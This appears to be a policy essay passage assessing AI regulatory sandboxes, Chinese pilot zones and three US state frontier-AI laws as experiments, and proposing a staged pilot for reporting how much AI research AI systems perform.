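The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. Lawmakers have moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to August 2027. An EU sandbox mostly offers guidance. A company agrees a plan with the regulator, tests its system for a limited time, and receives an exit report it can use as evidence of complying with the law. Regulators will not fine a company that follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company still has to pay for any damage it causes. Regulators can stop a test if nobody can reduce a serious risk.

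The Act also allows some tests on real people outside the sandboxes for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. In general, people have to consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The second condition comes close to making reversibility a legal requirement, though it does not cover every harm. For example, a bank can reconsider a loan that an AI refused, but by then the applicant may have lost the house.

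Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. The sandbox's main product so far is a set of guides to complying with the Act. These may well help companies, and they show officials which requirements confuse people, but they don't measure whether the systems became safer.

Britain's medicines regulator began the AI Airlock in 2024. Its first phase used five medical products to find out where existing rules are hard to apply to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, started AI Live Testing in 2025 and advises firms as they try AI on real customers. In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which is closer to Utah's model. It would let officials suspend particular rules for a trial, though not those on safety, consumer protection or workers' rights.

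The US federal proposal is much looser. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal regulations, which could last up to ten years according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. That is far too long for an experiment on AI. ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, so a ten-year waiver could outlast several generations of the technology being tested. Companies would also build their businesses around the exemption, making it hard to end whatever the results were.

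### Funding is not safety

The best-measured sandbox, which the FCA opened for financial technology in 2016, is older than any of these. The FCA admitted firms in batches for tests that usually lasted six months, limited the number of customers, and required each firm to have a plan for ending its test without harming them. It received 146 applications for the first two batches and accepted 50.

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche used the fact that firms entered the sandbox at different times to compare changes in their funding with changes at firms that had not entered. Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entry, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50 percent. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. This suggests that the sandbox helped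 partly by showing investors that a regulator had examined the firm and let it in.

The comparison is fairly good evidence about funding, although the FCA chose which firms to admit and may have picked ones that investors would soon have funded anyway. It is not evidence about safety, because investors fund firms they expect to be profitable. An insurer whose AI wrongly rejected one valid claim in 20 would pay out less, look more profitable and attract more money. This would look like a success in a study of funding, even though the insurer's customers were worse off.

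To measure safety, researchers would need to compare complaints and compensation per 1,000 customers at similar firms inside and outside the sandbox. But regulators watch sandbox firms more closely, so they would find a larger share of their problems, which might make the sandbox look worse than it was. To avoid this, an outside body would have to inspect both groups equally.

Governments often cite investment, jobs and the number of applicants when they defend sandboxes, partly because those figures are easy to collect. The figures are a fair way to judge whether a sandbox helps young companies, but they are misleading when officials use them to argue that a relaxed rule did no harm.

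### China's test sites

China has run policy experiments on a far larger scale. Ministries in Beijing try a policy in a few cities or provinces before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected records of more than 600 such experiments since 1980.

More than 80 percent of the experiments took place in sites that were, on average, richer than the rest of the country. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to incentives, since officials at several levels gain from a successful trial. Local politicians also put more money and effort into the policy during the trial than other places could match later. The central government did not fully correct for either effect, so it based national policy on the wrong lessons.

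Testing a policy mostly in well-run cities can overstate its national effect. Suppose a policy adds four points to growth in well-run cities and one point elsewhere, and a quarter of all cities are well run. Its national effect is 1.75 points. If eight of the ten test cities are well run, the average effect in the trial will be 3.4 points, almost twice as much. Adding more test cities chosen in the same way would make officials more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

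China chose its AI pilot zones for their strengths, so the pilots cannot show whether a policy would work in weaker places. The science ministry began approving zones for AI development and policy in 2019, and there were 18 by the end of 2021 (17 cities and one county). In its guidelines, the ministry asked for applicants with strong research institutions, a good industrial base and sound infrastructure. Choosing such places makes sense for building an AI industry quickly. But a rule on sharing hospital data that works in Beijing or Shenzhen, for example, may fail in a poor inland city with few engineers.

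Companies that volunteer for an AI reporting pilot would also be a favourable sample, and they might assign their best people to it while officials were watching.

### Three state laws

American states are meanwhile running an experiment that nobody designed. Each has its own law on the largest AI developers:

- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
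- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours.
- Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits by independent auditors from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to do so.

Comparing the states after a few years probably won't show which law works best, because the laws cover largely the same companies. A developer that has to notify New York within three days has little reason to wait another 12 before notifying California, so developers will probably meet the shorter deadline in both states. Researchers usually compare places that have a law with places that don't, but these laws leave no unaffected group for comparison.

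They could instead compare California before and after New York's law begins, but AI systems will also have become more capable, more people will be using them, and companies will have had another year to learn the rules. Federal officials may intervene against state laws. Serious incidents are rare, so a change in the number of reports could be due to chance. For example, California might receive four reports in 2026 and eight in 2027. With 12 reports and no change in the underlying rate, at least eight would fall in 2027 about one time in five.

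A better method is to compare reports on the same incident. If a company sends New York a report after three days and California a fuller one after 15, officials can check how many statements in the early report were wrong. If hardly any were, the extra 12 days add little. If half were, a short first notice followed by a longer report would make more sense. The two states would have to share confidential files, which they could arrange now.

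The audits could show how many serious incidents companies fail to report. If auditors find three unreported incidents at a company that had reported nine, the company's reports covered at most 75 percent of the total, and probably less, since auditors will miss some too. If California officials and the auditors both kept lists of incidents, they could estimate the total from the overlap, using the fish-counting method that works for two red teams.

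California's law also comes closest to the reporting question. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including for AI research. The summaries do not have to give AI's share of the research, but developers could report that figure through the confidential channel the law created.

### Which of these were probes?

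A safe-to-fail probe needs to limit the damage it can do, be reversible, reveal problems early, teach lessons that hold at a larger scale, and produce results in time to use them. Few of these schemes meet all five conditions, and several were not designed to.

| Scheme | What limits the harm | Main gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Drug list, doctors' approval | Company's own data, no comparison group | A probe, with weak measurement |
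| Nolla Health | Creams and gels only, automatic return to full review | No results yet | A probe, and the better designed |
| EU sandboxes | Regulators can stop a test | Most countries have little to show so far | Mainly help with compliance |
| FCA sandbox | Few customers, closing plans | Researchers measured funding | A probe for each firm, not for the rule |
| SANDBOX Act | Conditions on each waiver | Up to ten years | Mainly deregulation |
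| China's AI zones | Confined to a few places | Strong sites chosen on purpose | Industrial policy |
| State laws | Lawmakers can amend them | No end date, no comparison group | Ordinary laws that researchers can study |

Publicity is harder to classify, because almost every scheme brings some. Nolla Health announced the first state approval for an AI to issue initial prescriptions, which is good advertising for a young company. Utah anticipated this in its contract with Doctronic, which bars the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising or the media without written permission. The clause is worth copying because a company that has advertised its place in a trial will fight harder against ending it early.

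Product tests, such as those in the FCA sandbox, are often confused with tests of rules. A good test of a product can teach officials almost nothing about their own rules. To learn about a rule, they have to vary it, for instance by letting half the firms in a batch give customers a short risk warning and the other half a long one. The Utah pilots do test a rule, the one that reserves prescribing for licensed people, but they compare only stricter and looser supervision, one after the other.

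### A pilot for the reporting question

Officials who want companies to report when AI does most of their AI research could apply the lessons of these schemes in a 16-week pilot. They should invite every large developer, because there are too few to sample, and publish the names of those that decline. Each company should use the staff who would do the reporting under a real law and record the hours they spend. Otherwise the pilot will look successful but be hard to repeat, like the Chinese test sites.

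| Stage | What happens | Move on if |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Each company's staff work out AI's share of the research in ten invented sets of logs. The organisers know the right answers. | They come within five points on at least nine of the ten. |
| Weeks 5 to 12 | Two teams at each company count the same real month. One team counts straight. The other looks for the lowest figure that it could defend to an auditor. | The two figures are within ten points of each other. |
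| Weeks 13 to 16 | The organisers hand each company an invented month in which AI passes the threshold. The company reports, and a government official has to check the report and brief a minister. | The official finds the planted errors and the minister makes a decision within a week. |

Because the logs are invented, officials have a right answer that doesn't depend on one doctor agreeing with another, which Utah lacked. The pass mark of nine out of ten separates good counting from bad fairly well. A team that gets each set right 90 percent of the time has about a 74 percent chance of passing, while a team that is right 60 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance. If most teams fail, the definition is probably at fault, and the organisers should rewrite it and start the stage again.

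The middle stage uses two counts because companies have no reason to cheat in a voluntary pilot. One team looks for the lowest figure, as a company might later do quietly. An outside checker should read the logs on the companies' premises. If any figure leaks, the organisers should suspend the checks until they have found the cause, much as the acne pilot goes back to full review after a serious adverse event.

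In the final stage, each company should report twice, once with a 72-hour deadline and once with a 15-day deadline, in an order drawn by lot. The organisers can then count the errors in each report. With only a handful of companies, this test will detect only large differences in errors, which is good enough for choosing between deadlines that differ by a factor of five.

Before the pilot starts, the organisers should publish the pass marks and the name of the official who will decide whether each stage has succeeded. An evaluator who did not run the pilot should publish the results, including the failures, within a month of the pilot ending. The number of companies taking part, their opinions of the scheme and any investment they attract should not count as measures of success.

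Lawmakers can use the gap between the two counts to set a reporting threshold. Suppose the team looking for a low figure usually reaches one two-thirds as high as the straight count. If the law requires a report at 50 percent, a company that counts this way will report only when AI actually does 75 percent of its research. Lawmakers who want reports at 50 percent would have to set the threshold at about 33 percent and accept that an honest company would report early, or find a measure that is harder to manipulate, such as the computing power that automated research uses.
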